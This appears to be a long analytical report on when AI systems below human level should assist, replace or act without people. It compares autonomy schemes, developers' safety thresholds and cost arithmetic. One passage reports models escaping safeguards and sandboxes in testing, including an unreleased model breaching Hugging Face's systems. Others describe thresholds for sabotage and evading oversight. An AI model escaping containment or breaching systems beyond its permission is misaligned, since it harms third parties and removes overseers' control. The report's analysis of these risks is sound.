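An AI that is less accurate than a person can still help them more than a second person would, because it makes different errors. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five image-recognition models classify distorted pictures, then combined their answers statistically. The scores underlying the answers had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a model, compared with about 0.7 between two people. Adding a less accurate model to a person's answers could therefore improve the result more than adding another person's. However, a much weaker model, AlexNet, didn't always add as much as a second person would have.

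Current systems may not differ enough from people for this to work. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that these systems don't naturally meet the conditions for synergy on a range of forecasting tests, and that prompting them to make different errors has little effect.

### Whether people switch at the right times

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives a condition that is easier to check in practice. It assumes that the person and the AI keep any answer they agree on. If the person is better alone, there is synergy exactly when her switches to the AI's answer are right more often than they are wrong. In the example with independent errors, the AI is right in only 150 of the 350 disagreements, or 43 per cent, so switching at random would lower her score. If she switches 100 times and is right 65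 times, she gains 65 correct answers and loses 35, which raises her score from 80 to 83 per cent.

If the AI is better alone, the condition is reversed. The person must be right in more than half of the cases where she overrides it.

Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column below, calculated from their counts, covers cases in which the clinician and the AI disagreed and the clinician didn't switch.

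| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right when they kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
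| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |

Synergy appeared in the three studies where the AI was slightly weaker than the clinicians and in none of the four where it was stronger, which fits the rule. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong AI creates a "dominance trap" by discouraging people from correcting it. But in their counts for the four studies without synergy, clinicians kept their own answers in 68 to 87 per cent of disagreements and were wrong more often than right when they did, so they would have scored higher by accepting the AI's answer more often.

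Seven studies are too few to establish a general pattern, and several of them used a simulated AI. They still show that a manager who sees a loss needs to find out whether people followed the AI too often or too rarely, because the remedies differ.

### What confidence adds

To switch at the right times, a person needs some sign of which answers are reliable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) study how much an AI's stated confidence can help. They measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

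In the simplest version of their model, the person has the same chance *c* of being right on every question, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She also knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, and follows it whenever that is more often than she would be. If the AI's overall accuracy is *a*, the pair's accuracy is:

*c*[*a*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a*[1 − Φ(*r*)]

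Here *d* is the difference between the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, and logit *x* is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The value of *r* is (logit *c* − logit *a*)/*d* − *d*/2. The first part of the formula covers questions where she keeps her own answer, and the second covers questions where she follows the AI and it is right.

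For the person who is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, the formula gives:

| How well the AI's confidence separates right from wrong answers | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% |
| 0.76 | 84% |
| 0.89 | 88% |
| 1.00 | 95% |

These are upper limits, because real people don't know an AI's reliability so precisely or use it so consistently. But an experiment with 110 people supports the main idea. Participants watched coloured dots for three seconds, said which colour was most common, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. One AI was right 66 per cent of the time, but its confidence didn't help tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants using it were right 67 per cent of the time, about what they would have scored by copying it. Another AI was right only 55 per cent of the time, but its confidence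 separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, and it raised its users' accuracy from 57 to 78 per cent.

In Li and Steyvers's study, an AI slightly below human level was a better assistant than one well above it. It is less clear whether commercial systems can match this, because Li and Steyvers set the confidence scores themselves. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that language models' stated confidence tended to be 80 to 100 per cent whether or not their answers were right.

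Participants in the dot experiment also saw the correct answer after every attempt, which probably helped them learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had given participants this feedback. Where the AI explained its answers, synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. None of the studies had varied feedback deliberately, so something else about them could explain the difference, but it is still a good reason not to judge an arrangement by its first week.

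*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI's advice as new evidence even when it partly repeats what she already knows. If the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps her. If it is larger, a weak AI makes her do worse because she gives its advice too much weight, and a very strong AI does better alone than with her. The two can do better together than either would alone only if the AI's ability is between those levels, and this range shrinks and eventually disappears as the overlap grows.

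All these models treat the AI as an adviser whose answer the person can accept or reject, but a conversation may lead to an answer that neither would have reached alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people gained 16 to 24 percentage points by working with AI, including on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself. They gained even from a model that scored below the typical person working alone. The paper uses "synergy" for any gain over people alone, which this report calls augmentation, but with the weaker model the average gain would meet both definitions of synergy. In a second set of data, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong.

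### How much of the rule survives

The first half of the rule, that a system below human level should assist people, is still a reason to test such a system as an assistant. A weaker system can help if it makes different errors from its users and they can tell when to follow it. Otherwise, people may do better without it. A system that is below human level on average may still be suited to doing some of the work alone.

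The second half, that a system above human level should replace people, holds only in a narrower form. If the only alternative is to let people overrule the system as they see fit, the system alone will often be more accurate. But less accurate people can still improve a system's results if a formula combines their answers with the system's. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* by having neuroscience experts and language models tell real research abstracts from versions with altered results. The models were more accurate than the experts, yet adding a human judgement improved every combination of models. This improvement was no longer reliable when the formula ignored confidence. The researchers deliberately chose older models and test cases on which the gap between models and experts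 was small, and they warn that a far superior model might gain nothing from a human partner.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Suppose that in 1,000 translations, software alone makes 30 minor errors and 5 serious ones, while translators using it make 60 minor errors and 1 serious one. The software alone makes fewer errors, 35 against 61. But if a serious error does as much harm as 20 minor ones, the software's errors do as much harm as 130 minor errors and the translators' do as much as 80, so removing the translators would be a mistake.

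Synergy isn't a sufficient reason to keep people involved either. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that synergy is a relative measure, so a very inaccurate pair can show it if each partner is even worse alone. It also doesn't account for the size of the gain or what it takes to achieve it. If translators using the software are one percentage point better than the software alone but take an hour over each text, the company may reasonably prefer the software alone for texts where quality matters little.

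The rule's biggest weakness is that it gives a whole task to one role. Suppose a company has 600 product descriptions and 300 contracts to translate. Software produces acceptable translations of 95 per cent of the descriptions but 60 per cent of the contracts, while human translators manage 90 per cent of each.

| Who translates | Acceptable descriptions | Acceptable contracts | Total out of 900 |
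|---|---|---|---|
| The software | 570 | 180 | 750 (83%) |
| The translators | 540 | 270 | 810 (90%) |
| The software does descriptions, the translators do contracts | 570 | 270 | 840 (93%) |

The software is below human level overall, so under the rule it would be an assistant. The company gets a better result by using it instead of translators for the descriptions and not using it at all for the contracts. Nobody then has to judge when to trust it on a particular text, which people found difficult in the experiments. The company still assigns the work by comparing the software with people, but it makes the comparison separately for each kind of text.

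Evidence for this approach is promising but limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task to people and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 update associates dividing the work with better results but doesn't establish that it caused them. The approach also works only where the company can sort the cases in advance, as it can with descriptions and contracts.

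## Where existing schemes place autonomous systems below human level

Suppose the translation company has its software collect, translate and publish all product manuals, and nobody reviews the results. The software translates better than about 30% of professional translators and worse than the rest. Measured against professionals, this agent is below human level, but it is highly autonomous. The main classification schemes and the safety policies of three AI developers differ greatly in how they treat such an agent.

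### The autonomy levels of Morris and colleagues

Morris and colleagues define six levels of autonomy alongside their performance levels, and predict what ability each autonomy level needs. They call a general system "AGI" at every performance level, so "Exceptional AGI" means a general system that reaches at least the 99th percentile on most tasks. "Possible" and "likely" are their estimates of when people could successfully deploy and adopt a system at a given autonomy level.

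| Autonomy level | How the work is divided | Possible with | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts of it | Emerging narrow AI | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Competent narrow AI | Expert narrow AI; Emerging AGI |
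| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI are equal partners | Emerging AGI | Expert narrow AI; Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads; a person gives guidance or does parts of the task | Exceptional narrow AI | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | No entry | Exceptional AGI; superintelligence |

The level names describe the AI's role, whereas Feng and colleagues' names describe the user's. "Consultant" is therefore a low level here, because the AI waits for someone to consult it, but a fairly high one in their scheme, because the agent does most of the work and consults the user.

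The translation agent performs below the 50th percentile, so its performance is Emerging. Because it is a narrow system, the table lists it only as a possible tool. A general model that produced the same translations and performed about as well on most other tasks would be a likely consultant and a possible collaborator. The company is running the agent at level 5, where the table lists only general systems at or above the 99th percentile.

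Morris and colleagues link autonomy to ability mainly because a system working alone has to know when to ask for help. They think levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the system is good at skills such as recognising its own limits and understanding what people know and want. They define level 5 on the assumption that the system acts as people intend without continuous oversight, but still consults them when it should.

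This is a good reason for caution, but it supports requiring one particular ability rather than a percentile. Suppose two agents each translate 70 out of 100 manuals acceptably. The first publishes all 100, including the 30 bad ones. The second holds back 35 for a human translator, including 26 of its bad ones, so it publishes 65, of which 4 are bad. The agents translate equally well, but only the second has much of the ability Morris and colleagues consider necessary. Better systems may also tend to identify their likely errors more reliably, but the table's entries are predictions, and Morris and colleagues report no experiment that tests them.

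They add two caveats, one of which is that capability makes a level of autonomy possible but doesn't require it. Even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, people might still want to drive during lessons and driving tests, or when sensors fail. The table therefore shows the most autonomy each level of capability allows. It easily accommodates a capable system that people choose to restrict, but not a weaker one that they choose to leave unsupervised.

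The other caveat is that a general system may be much better at some tasks than others, which could justify more autonomy on those tasks. This is why a general system needs to be only Emerging to count as a likely consultant in the table, while a narrow one must be Expert. If the translation agent's rank averages strong work on parts lists and weak work on safety instructions, the company could let it publish the parts lists, but the caveat wouldn't justify this if the agent were at the 30th percentile on every kind of manual.

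The top of the table also fits narrow systems poorly. Morris and colleagues expect that a car able to drive itself anywhere would be an Exceptional or Superhuman narrow system. Such a car would need no driver, yet the table lists no narrow system above level 4, where a person still gives guidance or does some of the work.

Morris and colleagues also list example risks for each level of autonomy. For level 5 they give concentration of power and misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals people didn't intend. They mention incorrect execution of tasks, but as a risk of Emerging and Competent general systems that Expert ones would probably reduce. Anyone who looked up the translation agent by its autonomy would therefore find the risks of a very capable system and miss the most likely one, a garbled safety warning.

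### Whether agents in use refute the table

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues marked level 5 as "not yet unlocked" and gave autonomous personal assistants as the example. Companies have since given agents a great deal of work. OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

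This is weaker evidence against the table than it seems. Many agents write software, and on METR's coding tasks the leading models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, so these agents may not be below human level at their work. An agent whose user sets the task and reviews the result may also be closer to level 4 than to level 5. Morris and colleagues predict when deployment will succeed but don't define success, so companies' use of agents alone can't prove them wrong.

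However, some evidence suggests that developers granted autonomy too early. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes incidents in which models from leading developers escaped their safeguards and sandboxes (isolated computer environments) during testing. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach supports Morris and colleagues' condition that an agent must act as people intend. It is poor evidence about how well an agent must perform, because breaking into another company's systems takes considerable skill, so requiring a higher percentile wouldn't have prevented it.

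The table looks wrong as a forecast that people wouldn't hand over whole tasks until general systems reached the 99th percentile. Epoch AI found that leading models miss its employee standard, which suggests they are still well short of that level on much office work, and companies use them anyway. The table is still plausible as a warning about a general assistant that runs most of someone's affairs unsupervised.

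### Weak agents on simple tasks

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a developer may let a weak agent act alone on simple, well-scoped tasks, although the table discourages this. In their scheme, the translation agent is at level 5, where the user only observes, and its percentile does not affect the label.

The restriction to simple tasks matters because, as they warn, small errors can compound over many steps when nobody intervenes. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. It completes a 5-step task correctly about 90 per cent of the time, but a 50-step task only about 36 per cent. It could be good enough to work alone on the short task but not on the long one, even though the steps are equally easy.

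Feng and colleagues also think level 5 may be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. They recommend level 4, where the user only approves consequential actions and resolves problems, for work with many low-stakes decisions. These conditions are more practical than Morris and colleagues' percentiles because a designer can check them without knowing how the agent ranks among professionals.

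But they don't settle whether the translation agent is good enough, and neither would the autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues propose. To obtain one, a developer would submit an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent operates at a given level and no higher. Level 5 is the highest, so a developer seeking a certificate at that level would have almost nothing to prove. Feng and colleagues do suggest more rigorous tests of planning for agents at levels 4 and 5, but a buyer shouldn't treat the certificate itself as a mark of quality. Their assisted evaluation does take quality into account, through its pass mark, but the company may run the agent at a different level from the one the evaluation assigns.

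### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. The last column below applies their definitions to the translation agent.

| Dimension | Lowest grade | Highest grade | Translation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Depends entirely on whoever directs it | Does all its tasks without oversight | 5 |
| Efficacy | Can only observe | Has comprehensive control over a physical environment | 2 |
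| Goal complexity | Has no goal | Can generate its own goals and interpret vague ones | 2 |
| Generality | Can't do any task | Can do the full range of human cognitive tasks | 1 |

The efficacy grade depends on how much an agent can change and where it acts. An agent with limited powers gets 1 if it acts in a simulation, 2 if it affects the world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical objects directly. The translation agent gets 2 because its manuals have effects only when people follow them.

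None of the four dimensions measures performance against people. "Efficacy" here means causal impact. Goal complexity comes closest. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating it from the length of the tasks a system can reliably do, compared with the effort people need for them. This uses people to measure the size of the task, as METR does, but doesn't compare the quality of the system's work with that of human work. The generality levels refer to "mastery" without defining it, so it is unclear whether a translator at the 30th percentile would qualify.

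They grade AlphaGo, which beat leading professionals at the board game Go, 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. A similar program that lost to most club players would get the same grades, unless the term "mastery" excluded it.

The omission is understandable in a scheme for regulators, because what an agent can affect limits the harm it can do, but harm also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Two translation agents with the same profile could differ tenfold in how often they garble a safety warning. Lassiter and Bent make the same omission. None of their five dimensions (environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence) is defined by a comparison with people. Medical billing's Appendix S also classifies software without comparing its accuracy with a physician's.

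Morris and colleagues expect full autonomy to succeed only in extremely capable systems, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider it undesirable unless the system's capabilities are "significantly limited", its effects are wholly contained and it is robustly aligned. These positions are compatible because the first concerns the danger that an agent does its job badly, and the second concerns the danger that it is so powerful that people lose control of it. The translation agent's modest ability increases the first danger and reduces the second.

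### OpenAI's definition of AGI

Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI only if it is highly autonomous and can also "outperform humans" at most of the work that has economic value. The translation agent meets only the autonomy requirement, so the definition excludes it, as it does a pocket calculator.

How far the agent falls short depends on what the charter means by "outperform humans". Morris and colleagues match the definition to Exceptional AGI, at the 99th percentile, which would put the agent 69 percentile points too low. But the charter doesn't specify which humans. If beating the median worker were enough, the agent would be 20 points short.

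Morris and colleagues like that a definition based on economic value focuses on what systems can do, but object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They add that such a definition seems to require deployment, which theirs does not.

The same evidence can lead to different conclusions under different definitions of AGI. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he found that only a performance-based definition supported the claim. Under the economic definitions, the answer was unclear without evidence that the systems had replaced labour.

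Even that evidence wouldn't show that a system outperforms people. If the translation agent cost a fiftieth as much as a translator, the company might replace all its translators with it, including the 70% who do better work. A definition of AGI doesn't have to distinguish between systems that fall short of it, but a system that is "not yet AGI" could still take over someone's job.

### How safety policies refer to human researchers

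The leading AI developers have policies that call for stronger safeguards when their models reach certain thresholds. Several of the thresholds concern AI research, because models that speed up the development of better models could bring many other dangers sooner than people can prepare for them. Some of these thresholds compare the model with the developer's own staff.

| Developer | Comparison with researchers | Pace of AI progress |
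|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: about five times as fast as before |
| Anthropic | Replaces all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Twice as fast as before |
| Google | Replaces any team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Substantially faster than before |

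The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates a High level of capability from a more dangerous Critical one. Only the High level compares AI to an assistant for researchers. The Critical level compares it to "a superhuman research-scientist agent", as quoted in the essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

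The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a replacement threshold, which applies if models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, has a similar threshold for models that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities. "Any team" presumably means every team, since the standard would be much lower if it meant at least one.

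Anthropic's policy used to include a separate threshold set at a lower level of human ability. In the March 2025 version, this was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It wasn't relying on that judgement alone, because it had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by more capable models.

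A research agent at the 30th percentile of Anthropic's staff might well match a new recruit, in which case the 2025 threshold could have applied. But it wouldn't meet the substitution test in the July 2026 policy, because a replacement for the entire staff also has to do the work of the best researchers.

### Whether many cheap agents would register

Weaker agents may still pass these comparisons, because a developer can run thousands of them, and large numbers can make up for some lack of ability if someone can recognise a correct result. Suppose an agent solves a hard problem in one attempt out of five, and its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Leaving aside the cost of checking, ten attempts would meet Anthropic's cost limit if each cost no more than half as much as having a researcher solve the problem. Each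 attempt could cost only about a tenth as much as the researcher to meet Google's limit.

Repeated attempts don't help with problems the agent never solves, or with work such as choosing a research direction, where a good answer may be hard to recognise. A full replacement must also do this work, so a large group of weak agents could do most of a company's research and still fail the substitution tests.

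They would be more likely to meet a threshold based on the pace of progress. Suppose agents take over a share *s* of the research work and finish it in almost no time. People still have to do the rest, so total research output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). Progress may rise by less, since, as Anthropic notes, doubling research inputs doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that progress rises with the square root of output.

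| Share of work the agents take over | Maximum research output | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 times as much | 1.3 times as fast |
| 50% | 2 times as much | 1.4 times as fast |
| 75% | 4 times as much | 2 times as fast |
| 96% | 25 times as much | 5 times as fast |

On these assumptions, agents would have to do three quarters of the work to double the pace of progress, which is Anthropic's threshold, and 96 per cent to reach OpenAI's fivefold figure. Their rank among researchers matters only because it limits how much of the work they can do. People could also remain closely involved throughout. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* describes a plan to build an automated AI researcher while finding ways to keep people in the process of improvement. That arrangement could meet a threshold for pace without ever meeting one for full replacement.

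Kahn reports a claim that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for each day of human research. That would quadruple output if every day of work were equally useful, but it probably isn't, since agents may do a lot of work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. The figure therefore doesn't show how much faster AI is improving.

The disadvantage of thresholds for pace is that much of the acceleration may have happened by the time anyone can measure it. Google's applies when a model "has been used" to speed up progress. Anthropic's is somewhat better because it also applies if the company expects the pace to double. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's version is too permissive, that the company assesses itself, and that nobody has defined a "generational" improvement precisely enough to measure it.

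The essay proposes that developers halt when an independent body judges that METR's 50 per cent time horizon has passed two months. If that means two months of full-time work, the threshold is about 350 hours, or 13 times the 27 hours METR reported in November 2026. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach the threshold in a little over a year. The time horizon is easier to measure than a generation of progress, but it measures what one agent can finish alone, so it could also miss the combined effect of many weaker agents.

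### Thresholds without a human comparison

Some of the policies also have thresholds that a weak agent could meet without matching any researcher. One of Anthropic's covers systems that the company relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Google tracks whether a model is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that the company can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. These thresholds depend on what a system could do in its position, which is closer to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's concept of efficacy than to a percentile.

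OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold also describes an effect. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, classified the company's Astra model as Critical because, with the right tools and access, it could break into many well-defended systems through flaws that nobody had discovered before, and it didn't need step-by-step human guidance to do so. The threshold combines autonomy with a result and does not depend on how the model ranks among human hackers.

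A threshold can be hard to apply even when it doesn't compare systems with humans. Before that decision, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted a call for OpenAI to explain how the Critical threshold worked if its models' behaviour in July hadn't crossed it.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how far systems may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. It has left the exact thresholds open. Such limits wouldn't apply to a system that was below human level at everything, however many copies of it were running.

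The translation agent wouldn't meet any of these thresholds, and it shouldn't, because the policies deal with severe or catastrophic harm rather than bad manuals. So a company can't treat the fact that a model falls below a developer's threshold as evidence that the model is good enough to work unsupervised.

### Ladder, separate axes or joint requirement

The schemes combine ability and autonomy in different ways, and each treats some quite different systems as alike.

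| Approach | Example | Result for the translation agent | Systems it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked ladder | Morris and colleagues' autonomy table | Too weak for the autonomy it has | Equally skilled agents, only one of which knows when to ask for help |
| Separate axes | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile | High autonomy, low generality, limited effects | Agents at the 30th and 99th percentiles with the same powers |
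| Joint requirement | OpenAI's definition of AGI | Not AGI | A weak agent that works alone and an excellent one that needs approval |
| Replacement threshold | Anthropic's and Google's research thresholds | Not reached | One weak agent and a hundred thousand of them |

Morris and colleagues also grade performance, generality and autonomy on separate axes, so someone could describe the agent as "Emerging, narrow, autonomy level 5". The ladder in their scheme comes from their predictions about which combinations of grades will work, and people can use the grades without accepting the predictions.

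Separate axes lose the least information when describing a particular deployment, as long as one of them measures performance against a named human reference. One could record that the translation agent ranks near the 30th percentile of professional translators, handles only manuals, publishes without review, and can add pages to the company's website but not change anything else. That record would distinguish it from every other system in the table.

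A list of grades, however, doesn't tell a manager what to do. A ladder at least provides a default, which is to keep a person involved until the system performs very well. Someone who knows little about a system could reasonably start there. But the default is too strict where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, and an agent that doesn't stay within its limits isn't safe to leave alone even if it performs at a high percentile.

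## When a system below human level should act alone

A company can lose money by keeping people involved until its software performs as well as they do. Human work is expensive and slow, and some mistakes do too little damage to be worth paying to prevent. Whether a system below human level should act alone depends on how much human involvement costs, how many errors it prevents and how much harm those errors would do.

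### Why people use a system that does worse than they would

Software is usually much cheaper than a person, can serve thousands of customers at once, and works at night. In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that customers who used its AI assistant finished their business in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. Klarna also said the assistant was available around the clock in 23 markets and more than 35 languages (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Few companies could afford to keep speakers of all those languages on duty overnight.

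Sometimes nobody would otherwise do the work. The translation company wouldn't pay anyone to translate its customer reviews, so without a mediocre machine translation, foreign customers couldn't read them. A clinic without an eye specialist is in a similar position when it considers an imperfect screening program. The output then only has to be better than nothing, but it may not be. A patient whom the program wrongly clears might put off a visit to a specialist that she would otherwise have made.

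### The cost rule

All these considerations fit into one sum, which a company can work out for each way of arranging the work:

cost per case = handling cost + error rate × cost per error

The handling cost covers the software and any time people spend on the case. The cost per error covers fixing the mistake and the harm it does in the meantime. The best arrangement is the one with the lowest total. A system's rank among professionals isn't part of the total, although a better system will usually have a lower error rate.

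Suppose a company answers support requests, and an error costs it *X* dollars on average. A person costs $6 per request and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. An AI system costs $0.50 per request and gets 12 per cent wrong. The total cost per request, in dollars, is 6 + 0.05*X* for the person and 0.50 + 0.12*X* for the AI. These are equal when *X* is 5.50/0.07, or about $79. If errors cost less than that, the AI is cheaper even though it makes more than twice as many.

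The same calculation works when the alternative is to do nothing. If nobody is on duty at night and each unanswered request loses the company $4, it is better to let the AI answer as long as an error costs less than about $29.

### Adding the other arrangements

The company could also have a person check every reply before it goes out. If checking costs $2 per reply and catches 70 per cent of the AI's errors, the total cost is $2.50 per request, and 3.6 per cent of replies still go out with errors. This assumes that the checker never spoils a correct reply.

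A handoff is also possible, in which the AI answers most requests and passes the hardest fifth to a person. To find its error rate, the company needs separate figures for easy and hard requests. These would be consistent with the averages above:

| Requests | Share of the total | Errors by the AI | Errors by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 80% | 3% | 3.75% |
| Hardest | 20% | 48% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 12% | 5% |

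When the AI hands the hard requests to people, it gets 2.4 per cent of all requests wrong and people get another 2 per cent wrong, for a total error rate of 4.4 per cent. The company pays $0.50 for the AI on every request and $6 for a person on one in five, so the average request costs $1.70 to handle.

| Arrangement | Handling cost | Errors | Total if an error costs $10 | Total if it costs $50 | Total if it costs $200 | Cheapest when an error costs |
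|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | $6.00 | 5% | $6.50 | $8.50 | $16.00 | Never |
| AI alone | $0.50 | 12% | $1.70 | $6.50 | $24.50 | Less than about $16 |
| Handoff | $1.70 | 4.4% | $2.14 | $3.90 | $10.50 | About $16 to $100 |
| Full checking | $2.50 | 3.6% | $2.86 | $4.30 | $9.70 | More than $100 |

When an error costs $50, using the AI alone costs $2 less per request than using people alone. A manager who compared only those two options would let the support staff go and miss a further saving of $2.60 from the handoff. Comparing a system only with unaided people makes replacement look better than it is. In this example, that comparison favors replacement when an error costs up to $79, but replacement is the best choice only up to about $16.

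Adding a fifth arrangement would move the boundaries again. A person could check only the hardest 20 per cent of replies, which would cost $0.90 per request. If she still caught 70 per cent of the errors, 5.3 per cent of requests would go wrong, and this would be the cheapest arrangement when an error costs between about $6 and $91. She might catch fewer, since requests that are hard to answer are probably also hard to check.

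### What handoff and checking depend on

The handoff depends on the AI being able to tell which requests are hard. Suppose it still passes on a fifth of all requests, but only half of those are hard. The error rate rises from 4.4 to about 8.3 per cent, and the handoff is no longer the cheapest of the four arrangements at any cost per error. The AI alone is cheapest when an error costs up to about $24, and full checking is cheapest above that. With these numbers, the AI must identify at least two thirds of the hard requests for the handoff to be worth using.

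Models differ a good deal in a related skill, which is noticing that they lack information and asking a useful question about it. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, tests agents on this skill with HiL-Bench. In October 2026 the leading model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored about 80 and GPT-6 Astra about 65. Noticing a missing order number is easier than recognizing a misunderstanding of a complaint, so a company would still have to test the handoff on its own requests. It can also rely less on the AI's judgement by using fixed rules, such as sending every disputed payment to a person, and by letting customers ask for a person at any time.

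Hard requests may also take people longer. If hard requests cost $10 each and easier ones $5, the average for people alone is still $6, but the handoff now costs $2.50, the same as full checking, and results in more errors.

Full checking also works only if people read the replies they approve. If checkers catch less than about 63 per cent of the AI's errors, the handoff is both cheaper and more accurate. If they caught only 24 per cent, as the overworked translation editor did, 9.1 per cent of requests would go wrong, and the company would get very little benefit for its $2 a request.

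### Where the sum goes wrong

The rule treats errors as separate events with a known average cost, which fits human mistakes better than software faults. A tired employee may misquote the refund deadline once, but a program that has the deadline wrong will misquote it to everyone who asks. A regulator may also take notice of 2,000 misled customers when it would not take notice of one. And an error rate measured last month can't account for a fault introduced by this morning's update.

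When a system repeats the same mistake, one correction fixes every later reply, so the damage depends mostly on how soon someone notices. If a fault affects 2 per cent of replies, a person who reads 50 random replies a day has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it on the first day and a 95 per cent chance within three days. At $2 a reply, this costs $100 a day, far less than checking every reply. But reading a sample only helps if the company can still repair the harm after three days.

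When harm is irreversible, the average can hide most of the cost. Suppose one AI reply in 10,000 leads to a loss of $50,000, such as an unrecoverable payment to a fraudster, and a person makes the same mistake once in 100,000 requests. These errors add $5 to the AI's cost per request and $0.50 to the person's. Acting alone, the AI now beats people only if an ordinary error costs less than about $14, instead of $79. A trial of 1,000 AI replies has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such $50,000 error.

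A company can't sensibly include some harms, such as a death, in the sum. It is better to limit what the system can do, for example by letting it answer questions about an account but not close one or send money abroad, and then apply the cost rule to the actions it can still take.

The result also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose an error costs the company $10 in repeat calls and costs the customer $40 in late fees and wasted time. If the company counts only its own costs, it should let the AI work alone, at $1.70 against $2.14 for the handoff. If it also counts the customer's costs, the handoff is much cheaper, at $3.90 against $6.50. The company has no financial reason to choose the handoff unless customers leave, or a law or contract makes it pay for the harm. I expect this to be the most common way the rule goes wrong in practice, because a company can do the arithmetic correctly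 and still reach the wrong answer by leaving out customers' costs.

### "So-so" technologies

The sum also leaves out harm to workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), argue that automation displaces people from some tasks but also raises productivity, which lowers prices and increases demand for the tasks people still do. A "so-so" technology is just good enough for companies to adopt. It displaces as many workers as a brilliant technology would, but brings little of the productivity gain that might create work for them elsewhere.

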